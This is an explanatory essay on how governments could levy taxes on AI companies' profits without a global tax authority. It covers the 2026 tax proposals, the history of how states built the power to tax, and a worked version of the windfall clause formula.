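# Collecting Levies on AI Profits Without a Global Tax Authority

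## What a levy on AI gains needs before anyone pays it

A levy on AI gains is a payment, required by law or contract, out of the money that artificial intelligence brings in. Lawmakers and economists proposed dozens of such levies in 2026, when sales at the leading AI companies were multiplying and many officials feared that software would replace workers, whose wages supply most government tax revenue. These companies sell nearly everywhere, but each government can tax only within its own jurisdiction, and there is no global tax authority. A proposal therefore has to specify both the rate and which government or contract could make a given company pay.

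### One dollar, from the user to the chip factory

Suppose a student in Munich buys a study assistant for one dollar from a small software company in Dublin. The company rents the AI model inside its product over the internet from a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, and pays according to the number of tokens (small pieces of text or data) that the model reads and writes. If the developer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, part of the dollar goes to the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, gives Delaware as its legal home and San Francisco as its head office.

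AI developers soon pay out most of the revenue they collect. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on serving tokens to customers, and $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar, on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models. Much of the money goes to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the data centers and chips. Their head offices are on the American west coast, but their data centers are in many US states and foreign countries. The cloud companies buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, a designer in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia owns no chip factories and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make its chips, mostly in Taiwan.

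Every stop on this route has a government that can tax it. Germany charges value-added tax (VAT) on the student's purchase, and the Dublin company adds it to the bill. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Ireland taxes the software company's profit. The US federal government taxes the profits of Anthropic, the cloud companies and Nvidia at a headline rate of 21 percent, and Taiwan taxes the factory's profit. Places that host data centers can tax the land, the equipment and the power. Virginia's lawmakers approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

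Governments collect less than this suggests. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Profitable companies pay well under the headline rate. He cites effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. By his count, those three companies, Meta and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) notes that the tax code also subsidizes borrowing to build AI data centers.

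### The vocabulary of a tax

Faivre and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University break a tax into parts that a legislator has to choose separately. Five of these parts appear in every scheme for taxing AI. The table shows them for an ordinary sales tax and for one possible levy on the paid use of AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Sales tax in a shop | Levy on paid AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax base | What the levy is charged on | The price of the goods | Tokens, or the price of tokens |
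| Taxpayer | Whoever legally owes the money | The buyer | The customer |
| Remitter | Whoever must send the money to the government | The shop | The developer |
| Rate | The charge per unit of the base | A percentage of the price | A fraction of a cent per token, or a percentage of the bill |
| Incidence | Who ends up poorer | Buyer, shop or both | Customer, developer, or the customer's own clients |

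Incidence, meaning who ultimately bears the cost, is the only element of a levy that a statute cannot set. If a law makes developers liable and they raise their prices by the full amount of the levy, their customers bear the whole cost, even though only the developers owe the government money. How developers and customers split the burden depends on how easily each can forgo the sale.

Any company the money passes through could serve as taxpayer or remitter, and the choice determines what gets taxed. A charge on tokens sold to customers misses the computing used to build new models, which at Anthropic in early 2026 cost four times as much as serving customers. A charge on purchases of data-center computing covers both, but Faivre and Cen observe that a large firm can escape it by building its own data centers. An excise (a tax on one specific good or activity) on the electricity that data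 centers use covers those too. But it also covers ordinary computing unrelated to AI, unless the law separates the two, which is hard to do.

It is hard to define which firms and products a levy should cover. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and whether it matters that the original model was free to download. Companies will relabel products or split themselves up to avoid the levy. One remedy Faivre and Cen suggest is to tax things companies already record in their accounts, such as profit or electricity. Another is to charge any company that advertises an "AI product" as an AI company. The second idea is clever, but a firm could presumably avoid the charge by dropping the term "AI" from its advertising.

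### Where a state's power to tax stops

A parliament can write a tax law about almost anyone, but to collect the tax, officials need power over something the debtor owns or wants. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. German tax inspectors therefore cannot search an office in San Francisco or freeze an account there, and foreign courts may refuse to do it for them. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let India recover unpaid tax from an English company that was winding up its affairs. Some treaties now oblige states to help one another collect tax, but each state decides which to sign.

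Without a global tax authority, a government can enforce a levy only through what lies inside its border: an office, a bank account, a data center, a local firm that owes the foreign company money, or customers the company does not want to lose. Customers are much harder to move than most of the AI business. Faivre and Cen list data centers, model training, intellectual property ownership and reported profits among the things that firms could shift to places with lower taxes.

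No international body can currently enforce a worldwide levy on AI profits. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that drafts common tax rules, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government or to a supranational authority", which allows for a tax office above the level of states. But an international organization has only the powers that its members give it by treaty, and no treaty empowers one to demand the worldwide accounts of any company it chooses, work out what the company owes and seize its property if it does not pay. The United Nations, for example, cannot tax companies and bills governments for its regular budget.

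### Four steps of collection

Collecting a levy requires a duty to pay, a measurement of what is owed, a transfer of money, and a penalty for refusal. Suppose someone buys a $50 lamp in a US state with a 6 percent sales tax. The state's statute creates the duty to pay. The till measures what is owed by recording the price and calculating the $3 tax. The shop collects $53 from the buyer and later transfers $3 to the state. If the owner keeps the $3, tax officials can compare the shop's returns with its bank deposits and its suppliers' invoices. They can then add interest and fines, cancel its sales permit, and eventually seize its stock.

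The buyer owes the tax but never deals with the tax office. The state monitors a few thousand shops instead of several million shoppers, and each shop has an address, a permit and goods that state officers can reach.

The VAT on the student's dollar works in much the same way, with the Dublin company in the shop's role. A German claim on Anthropic's profit from that dollar would be much weaker. Germany could write the duty to pay into law, but the accounts that would show the profit are in California, as are most of the assets German officials might seize. Even when a government has full access to the accounts, profit shifting, the practice of arranging them so that profit appears where tax is low, distorts the measurement of profit. The first step, creating a duty to pay, can also be done by contract. Under a windfall clause, for instance, an AI firm binds itself to give away part of any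 extreme profits.

Faivre and Cen consider the existing tax system one of the best arguments for taxing AI rather than regulating it in some new way, because firms already know how to file returns and governments already know how to audit them. The argument is strong for a government with the company inside its borders. It is weaker for other governments, whose auditors can help only once there are returns to audit.

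### What people proposed in 2026

Two surveys cover the proposed taxes. Ramzanali's list for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, sorts 34 taxes by what they fall on: ten on data centers and cloud computing, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation by employers, and five general reforms such as a VAT or a wealth tax. The other survey is *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur for Brookings, a Washington research institute. Several of the ideas have reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a one-time tax in company stock to start a public fund. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Senator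 Ron Wyden wants to limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax.

The case for new levies begins with how much governments rely on taxing wages. Taxes on labor bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), and about three-quarters according to Ramzanali. Bloomberg Government reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion. An employer who replaces a clerk with software stops paying payroll tax on the clerk and owes none on the software. The savings go to owners, whose income US law taxes more lightly than wages. In the worst case considered by Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, developed countries would lose 15 percent of their tax revenue. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at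 George Washington University, makes an argument that doesn't depend on forecasts about jobs. He says the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals, so governments need something new even if AI is an ordinary technology.

Opponents answer that income and consumption remain taxable no matter how they are produced. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, told Bloomberg Government the same and doubted that AI would displace workers too fast for governments to cope. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the argument about wages altogether, including the claim that the tax code favors capital over labor. The Tax Foundation argues that the present system will raise revenue from AI investment anyway. It estimates that Senator Mark Warner's plan to deny bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment at once,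 would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu prefers shifting taxation toward consumption, which he thinks is worthwhile whatever AI does.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel take the worry about workers seriously but oppose a special AI tax. They draw on economic modeling by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of gross domestic product to 175 percent by 2056. In the modeling, AI-driven growth lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Debt still reaches about 126 percent even with the largest reduction, which comes in the scenario where workers lose jobs and the gains go to the top. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's share. Gordon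 and Patel conclude that taxing capital income properly would do more than any narrow tax on AI.

That argument is persuasive for the United States, whose laws cover most of the developers, cloud companies and chip designers, and many of their shareholders. It is weaker for a country that has only the users. Germany can use its existing VAT to tax what its residents spend on AI, but the profits, and most of the capital income from them, arise where German law has little reach. For most governments, then, existing taxes may well be enough to tax consumption but not profit.

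### Raising money or slowing AI down

Some supporters of an AI tax want the revenue, while others want less AI, or at least slower adoption. The economist Simon Johnson, for example, has called a compute tax (a levy on computing power) a sensible way to slow automation. Gordon and Patel point out that the two aims conflict. A tax that sharply cuts the use of AI also shrinks its own base, which limits the revenue it can raise.

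An invented example shows how much the rate can differ depending on which of the two aims it serves. Suppose people buy 100 units of an AI service at $1 each, and each 10-cent price increase reduces sales by 10 units. If the seller passes the full levy of t dollars per unit on to buyers, they buy 100 × (1 − t) units and the government collects 100 × t × (1 − t) dollars.

| Levy per unit | Units sold | Revenue |
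|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 90 | $9 |
| 50 cents | 50 | $25 |
| 90 cents | 10 | $9 |

A finance ministry that wanted the most revenue would choose a levy of 50 cents. A government that wanted to cut use by nine-tenths would choose 90 cents and collect no more than it would at 10. Real buyers will be less predictable, and nobody knows how strongly they would react to a large levy on AI. If they barely react, the levy will raise good revenue but do little to slow AI.

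The aim of a levy also affects the choice of base. Faivre and Cen explain that a government trying to discourage something should tax a quantity that the payer can reduce, at a rate close to the harm that each unit does to others. To raise money, it does better with a base that changes little when taxed. True windfall profits come closest to such a base, since by definition the investment would have gone ahead without them. Gordon and Patel accept this but warn that such profits are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away.

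Relocation can defeat both purposes of a compute tax. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, expects such a tax to drive investment abroad. A developer that trains its next model in another country pays the first country no tax on that computing but still builds the model.

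## How the power to tax built the authority of states

Rulers had trouble taxing things that could be moved or hidden long before AI existed. Historians and economists who have studied how rulers raised taxes mostly agree that the power to tax and the authority to govern developed together. Kings needed clerks, ledgers and courts to raise money, and parliaments gained much of their power by granting or refusing them that money. European states took centuries to build fiscal capacity, the practical ability to assess and collect taxes.

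The collector of a worldwide levy on AI would also start with few officials and little authority. Some past collectors went on to govern the people who paid them, and this one might too.

### From the prince's own income to taxes

Schumpeter (1918), an Austrian economist, asked in *The Crisis of the Tax State* whether Western economies could bear the cost of the First World War. He began with the German and Austrian princes of the late Middle Ages, who had no general right to tax. They paid for their courts and wars out of their own income, mostly rents, fees and feudal dues. When mercenaries and wars against the Ottoman Empire cost more than they had, they borrowed. When they could borrow no more, they asked the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns for money, arguing that the war was a "common exigency", a danger to everyone.

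The assemblies agreed to pay for that purpose and often collected the money themselves. But the tax and its collectors could serve other purposes too, and princes gradually took control of both. Schumpeter thought the modern state grew out of this arrangement, which made the phrase "tax state" almost redundant. He also saw a limit to how much such a state could take, because it depends on private earnings and people stop earning if it taxes them too heavily.

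*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) recounts that the English once expected their kings to live on revenue from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's minister, broke with this custom in the 1530s by drafting a bill that raised money for purposes other than war.

### War and the protection racket

Tilly, an American sociologist, gives a harsher account than Schumpeter. He compares early governments to racketeers who charge shopkeepers for protection from dangers the racketeers partly create. In his account, a lord who wins a war becomes dominant in a territory and needs men, food and money for the next war. To get them, he appoints tax collectors and account keepers and sets up police and courts. These institutions weaken his local rivals, so he can extract more and fight larger wars. Tilly thinks few rulers intended to build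 a state this way.

The sums that states raised for war grew quickly. King Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522 to fight Emperor Charles V. By 1715 the French crown owed about 3 billion francs, roughly eighteen years of its revenue. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Taxes rarely fell back to prewar levels.

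Tilly also explains why some states needed many more officials than others. Brandenburg-Prussia, a small state, built an immense bureaucracy to support an army as good as its larger neighbors'. Holland raised high taxes with few officials because it was rich and commercial. Taxes on land cost more to collect than taxes on trade, especially when large flows of goods passed through a few checkpoints.

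In this account, consent came late, when vigorous resistance from ordinary people led rulers to concede rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. These concessions limited what later rulers could do.

### Bargains with taxpayers

Margaret Levi, a political scientist, also assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) she describes three limits on them. The first is bargaining power, which depends on what each side can withhold from the other. The second is the cost of negotiating a tax, measuring what people owe and catching evaders. The third is the ruler's discount rate, or how much he prefers money now to money later. For example, a king who may lose his throne next month has little reason to tax a merchant lightly so that the merchant can keep paying for twenty years.

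To keep costs down, a ruler needs what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which taxpayers choose to pay but know that the state punishes the evaders it catches. They keep paying as long as the ruler keeps his side of the bargain and most other people pay too. In a country with a million taxpayers, officials have 50,000 people to chase if 95 percent pay without prompting, but 500,000 if only half do, and those who pay may then start to feel foolish for doing so. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2012) add that people comply more readily when they accept that officials have a right to govern.

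Britain's excise, a tax charged mostly to producers, relied on both inspection and consent. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer argued that it did much to make Britain a great power. Excise officers, who entered the service by examination, walked regular rounds of breweries and workshops, measured the vats and wrote down the results for a supervisor to check. Their number grew from about 1,200 in 1690 to nearly 5,000 in the early 1780s. According to the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state*, Brewer judged that the excise service came closer to Max Weber's idea of a bureaucracy than any other government agency in eighteenth-century Europe.

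The choice of goods helped the state collect the excise. According to EH.Net's review of Ashworth's *Customs and Excise*, the tax fell largely on necessities such as soap, candles, beer and leather, which people kept buying when the price rose. Customers hardly noticed the tax because the brewer or soap maker paid it. But when the prime minister, Robert Walpole, proposed extending the excise to wine and tobacco in 1733, protests forced him to drop the plan, even though he had the best tax service in Europe.

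Brewer may be wrong to emphasize goods made at home. Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, note that the excise also fell on traded goods. They separated the two kinds of revenue and found that traded goods supplied over half of Britain's indirect taxes around 1800. On these figures, much of Britain's revenue came from overseas trade, which was easier to monitor than thousands of workshops.

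### The tax office as an investment

*The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats the ability to collect taxes as something that earlier governments had to pay for, like a road, whereas economists usually assume that a government can collect whatever tax it enacts. The paper's model explains why a government might decline to build this ability even when it needs money.

A simplified version has two groups of equal size, one of which holds power. The group in power decides whether to build a tax office that will later raise an extra dollar per person. There is a chance w that the country will then need something that benefits everyone, such as defense, worth b dollars for each dollar spent. Otherwise whoever is in power hands the money out. Political institutions guarantee the group out of power a share s of these handouts, from zero to one half. Today's rulers have a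 chance L of losing power before then. For them, the extra dollar is worth

w × b + (1 − w) × 2 × [(1 − L) × (1 − s) + L × s].

The 2 appears because collecting a dollar per person and giving the money to only half the people provides two dollars to each recipient. Members of the ruling group pay the tax too, so they gain only if the result exceeds one dollar by enough to cover the cost of the tax office. The table shows four invented cases, all with b = 3.

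| Situation | w | L | s | Value of the extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War likely, handouts shared equally | 0.5 | any | 0.5 | $2.00 |
| War unlikely, handouts shared equally | 0.1 | any | 0.5 | $1.20 |
| War unlikely, winner takes all, rulers likely to fall | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 | $0.75 |
| War unlikely, winner takes all, rulers secure | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | $2.10 |

Rulers who expect to lose power and get nothing afterwards will not build a tax office for their enemies to use, but secure rulers will, even if they mean to use it against half the population. When war is likely, building one is worthwhile for nearly everyone, because all sides want the army it would fund. Besley and Persson give the example of Sweden, which introduced a general income tax in 1861 and a progressive one in 1903, both times to increase military spending.

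### Force or consent

Schumpeter, Tilly, and Besley and Persson agree that war drove taxation, but they disagree about what rulers did when they ran out of money. In Schumpeter's account, the prince had to ask the assemblies for money because they could refuse. Tilly describes lords who took what they needed and gave people a voice only when they fought back. In Besley and Persson's model, either kind of ruler may build a tax office, depending on how secure he is and how much his subjects' interests overlap.

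Levi's account fits the later history best. Few people keep paying for long if their neighbors evade without penalty, and no ruler has the means to force everyone. But it explains less about how the first tax collectors established themselves. Written records don't help either, since early states produced most of them. Two groups of researchers have instead looked for evidence, one in the crops of early societies and the other in a region where the modern state had largely lost control.

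### Grain and the first states

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the kind of crop people grew mattered more to the rise of states than the amount. Many scholars since Adam Smith have held instead that farming produced a food surplus, which fed kings, soldiers and priests. Barley ripens all at once, and farmers have to store it to eat through the year, so a tax collector can find the barn, take a share and carry it to a distant capital. Cassava, a tropical root, stays in the ground until somebody wants it and rots soon after harvest, so there is little to seize.

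On this theory, taxation can create the surplus. If a ruler takes grain from farmers who have none to spare, the population shrinks. The remaining farmers have more land each and grow more per person, and the ruler takes the difference.

Mayshar and colleagues first tested the idea on 1,248 preindustrial societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas* database, which grades political organization in five levels, from no authority above the village to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals averaged about 0.7 levels higher than the others. This alone proves little, since kings might have ordered people to plant grain. The researchers therefore used climate, which no king could change, to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place. Using this natural advantage to compare societies, they found that growing cereals raised political organization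 by more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. More productive land had no such effect once they took the crop into account.

Mayshar and colleagues found a similar pattern after 1492, when crops crossed between the Americas and the rest of the world. Political hierarchies became more complex where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, but not where they merely made the land more productive. The evidence on taxes themselves is thin, because the researchers had tax data for only 56 societies. They also warn that other features of grain, such as its usefulness in trade, might explain the results.

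The main estimate is somewhat fragile. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the original numbers almost exactly, then tried other reasonable choices with the same data. When they capped the most extreme 3 percent of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies alone, dependence on agriculture predicted hierarchy better than cereals did. The replication covered only the analysis of the *Atlas*, not the evidence from ancient cities and the exchange of crops.

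A newer study using a different method mostly supports the grain theory. Neighboring peoples may have inherited both their crops and their system of chiefs from a common ancestor, so counting each people as a separate case can exaggerate the evidence. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) corrects for this by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. In its best-fitting model, states arose in societies that already grew grain and almost never in others. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of statehood as a cause, which is consistent with the claim that rulers brought about the surplus.

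Of the 90 states in the data, 14 relied mainly on something other than grain, and most of those were in tropical Africa. Only 83 societies had data on taxes. Among these, half of the grain growers levied taxes, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Societies with taxes were also much more likely to have writing, perhaps because collectors needed to record who had paid. Writing was present in 12 of the 30 societies with taxes and 5 of the 53 without. These studies make it likely that grain helped early rulers, though how much is uncertain.

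### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups have taxed, policed and sometimes governed villages since the 1990s. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when these groups chose to do so. His team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013 by interviewing households and training local history specialists. People can misremember events that far back, so the surveyors compared accounts and settled differences at a day-long meeting in each village.

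The economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits, who take everything and leave, from stationary bandits, who stay. Because a stationary bandit can collect again next year, he has reason to take only part of what people have and to protect them from other bandits.

Sánchez de la Sierra used two minerals to test what makes a bandit settle. Coltan is a bulky ore used in electronics. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds 1 to 10 grams a day and can hide it easily, sometimes by swallowing it. The price of coltan jumped from $90 to $590 per kilogram in 2000, when processors rushed to buy it after Sony announced the PlayStation 2. Gold rose steeply after 2006. Because the armed groups could not have caused these changes in world prices, he could compare how they behaved in coltan areas, gold areas and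 places with neither.

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups attacked coltan areas and then settled at the mines. They put up roadblocks, inspected and taxed the sacks of ore, and offered protection. A doubling of the US price of coltan raised an index of taxation, armed control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, which traders used to fly the ore out.

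Armed groups mostly did not tax gold output, but they did tax the people who mined it. They sold permits to work at the mines and settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. Doubling the gold price raised the index of armed control and protection in those villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Groups also taxed food markets and became more likely to run a tax administration. One group, the NDC-R, took a census in each of its villages, charged 38,480 adults a monthly poll tax and taxed businesses 10 percent of their turnover.

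The high coltan price, however, led armed groups that could tax sacks at the mine to dismantle their tax offices and courts in nearby villages. Collectors seem to build an administration only when they need one, a pattern that also worries people who study states that depend on oil revenue. Tilly's contrast between Prussia and Holland is consistent with this.

The Congo study is also the best evidence here on force and consent. Force came first, since all these collectors arrived with guns. But households remembered village militias as legitimate in 75 percent of cases and national army units in 69 percent, against 17 percent for groups tied to foreign interests. Household welfare, measured by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in, was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias than Sánchez de la Sierra would otherwise expect, with no such gain under groups tied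 to foreign interests.

Losing a stationary bandit can also be dangerous. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a Congolese military operation stopped rebels from levying taxes, the rebels plundered villagers' property instead.

### A toll at the mouth of the Baltic

Barley, beer and coltan are bulky, and collectors knew where to find them. Ships in a narrow strait are even easier to find. Tilly writes that Denmark's position at the entrance to the Baltic gave it an extraordinary opportunity to profit from customs. From the 1420s, the Danish crown made ships stop and pay a toll at Helsingør, where the Sound between Denmark and what is now Sweden is only about four kilometers wide. A castle with cannon stood on the shore. Captains could try another passage, but the crown charged a toll there too.

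At first the crown charged a fixed sum per ship. From the sixteenth century it also charged for cargo, usually 1 or 2 percent of the value. Inspectors could not unload every hold to check, so captains declared the value themselves, and the king reserved the right to buy the cargo at the declared price.

The rule gave captains a financial reason to declare their cargo's true value. Suppose a cargo worth 1,000 Danish rigsdaler owed a toll of 1 percent. A captain who declared it at 600 saved 4 rigsdaler, but if the king bought it at that price, the owner lost 400. More generally, if the toll rate is t and the king's chance of buying is p, each rigsdaler left undeclared saves t rigsdaler in toll and loses p on average, so understating the value is profitable only if t is larger than p. With a toll of 1 percent, the king had to buy little more than one in a hundred undervalued cargoes to make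 understatement unprofitable on average. He needed cash and a market in which to resell the goods, but very few auditors.

Shipping nations resisted Denmark's toll on the Sound for centuries. In 1645 a Dutch war fleet escorted merchant ships through without paying, and Denmark soon agreed to lower rates for the Dutch. Sweden won an exemption for its ships that lasted until 1720. In 1855 the United States gave notice that it would end its treaty with Denmark and stop paying, arguing that Denmark had no right to charge for passage between two open seas. Denmark could have fired on American ships, but it chose to negotiate. Under a treaty of 1857, the main shipping nations paid Denmark more than 30 million rigsdaler to abolish the toll, with Britain paying about a third.

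The toll lasted more than four centuries without a large bureaucracy or the consent of the payers' home countries. It depended on control of the strait, cannon to enforce payment, and the willingness of stronger powers to tolerate the arrangement.

### Collectors for hire

A ruler without customs officers could also auction the right to collect a tax for a few years, a practice called tax farming. The winner paid a fixed sum, often partly in advance, and kept whatever he collected above it. If a tax farmer bid 100,000 coins, spent 15,000 on collection and brought in 130,000, he made a profit of 15,000. The ruler got a predictable income without hiring anyone, but he might never learn how much his subjects had paid. A tax farmer whose lease ended in a year also had no reason to care whether they could pay the year after.

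French kings relied on such contractors, who were often also their lenders. Tilly calls the business risky but lucrative. The largest firm, the General Farm, collected customs and the hated salt tax and had its own armed guards. Revolutionaries abolished the firm in 1791 and three years later guillotined 28 of its partners, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. England had already replaced its tax farmers with salaried officials, for customs in 1671 and for the excise in 1683. The excise service that Brewer admired grew out of that change.

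The East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, became Bengal's tax collector and took over its government. Its army defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in 1764. In 1765, the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue and run civil justice in Bengal and neighboring provinces. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. A local prince, the nawab, remained nominally responsible for policing and criminal law.

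The Company's directors hoped to buy Indian goods with Indian taxes and stop shipping silver from Britain. At first they left the collecting to Indian officials. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people, but the collectors barely reduced their demands. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, wrote to London that at least a third of the inhabitants had died and that revenue in 1771 had still been higher than in 1768. Also in 1772, the Company took direct charge of collection, auctioned the land revenue to tax farmers and set up courts under its own officials. It also stopped paying the emperor. The revenue helped pay for a larger army, which conquered much of the rest of India. The British government gradually tightened its supervision and took over completely in 1858.

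### What carries over to a levy on AI

The East India Company's rule in Bengal depended on more than collecting a large levy. The Company already had an army and had just won a war with it. It kept the surplus, and the emperor who had granted the *diwani* was too weak to take it back. France's tax farmers also had guards and kept their surplus, but the king could cancel their lease, and they never governed France. Denmark collected money from the ships of much of Europe but gained no authority over London or Amsterdam. Shops that collect sales tax and employers that withhold and report income tax do not gain the power to govern either.

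For an AI levy, it matters who keeps the surplus revenue, who can dismiss the collector and who commands the police or army that enforces the levy. A private firm that collects for a government under rules it cannot change is very different from the East India Company, which kept the surplus from Bengal's taxes and commanded its own army.

The lesson about visible goods probably carries over more directly. Tax collectors started with goods they could see, such as grain in barns, sacks on a road and ships in a strait. Profit is more like gold, because a company can hide it in its accounts. If states respond as they did with gold, those that cannot find a company's profit will try to tax its premises, workers or customers instead. This mechanism is worth looking for, but it cannot be used to predict how much a given levy would raise.

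The historical record also covers successful states better than failed ones. Tilly notes that most of the European political units trying to become states around 1500 had disappeared within a few centuries, and historians know much less about how those units taxed and why they failed. There is also no good precedent for a levy owed by a few companies with customers in nearly every country. Denmark could stop a ship with cannon, but nothing comparable can stop an AI model's answers from reaching users everywhere at once.

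Consent to a levy on AI profits may be even harder to get. The assemblies Schumpeter describes paid because they feared the same enemy as the prince, and in Besley and Persson's model even rivals are willing to fund a tax office when they share a need. Governments would have to find a use for the money that they all value, and the countries that are home to the AI companies would have the most to lose by agreeing.

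## The windfall clause as a contract to give away extreme profits

A company can promise to pay before any government agrees on a tax. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever exceed what any company has earned before. They developed the idea at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They offered it for debate and wrote that they were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

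### Who promises what to whom

The company that signs, called the signatory, makes its promise to a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The distributor is the other party to the contract, so it can legally claim the money.

The clause takes effect when the signatory's annual profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, reaches a set share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall begins at 1 percent. Their shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead describes a windfall by its cause, as profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

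The proposal leaves open who the distributor should be and sketches three possibilities. The first is a fund whose experts choose the projects that do the most for human welfare. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a group of teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

### The formula

O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative formula that works like income tax brackets. In the table, P is the company's profit and G is gross world product.

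| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (P − 0.001G) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.00009G + 0.20 × (P − 0.01G) |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0.01809G + 0.50 × (P − 0.10G) |

A company whose profits equal 2 percent of gross world product pays nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent on the next 0.9 percent and 20 percent on the last 1 percent. That comes to 0.209 percent of gross world product, or about 10 percent of its profits.

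The other example is set in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars on an OECD projection. A company with $5 trillion in profits owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion.

The total owed rises smoothly even though the rate jumps at each threshold. The company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar of profit, so it never gains by holding its profits down. The 1 percent bracket raises little money, but it lets both sides practice carrying out the agreement while the stakes are low. A company that has already made small payments would also find it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

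### What the formula would collect now

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, with profits above the first threshold. Apple's 2018 profits fell below it, at about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

At least two companies at the center of the AI boom have since crossed the first threshold, which is $117 billion based on 2025 world output of about $117 trillion. Nvidia earned roughly $140 billion before tax in its financial year to January 2026, and Alphabet earned roughly $160 billion in 2025. Anthropic is far below the threshold. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), it lost $42 billion in 2025 and would still have lost about $8 billion without a large accounting charge.

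| Company | Latest annual profit before tax | Payment due | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $140 billion | About $230 million | 0.16% |
| Alphabet | About $160 billion | About $430 million | 0.27% |
| Anthropic | Loss | Nothing | None |

Alphabet would pay less than the $446.7 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The payment would be about 0.25 percent of Alphabet's profits, although Google announced before going public in 2004 that it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to good causes.

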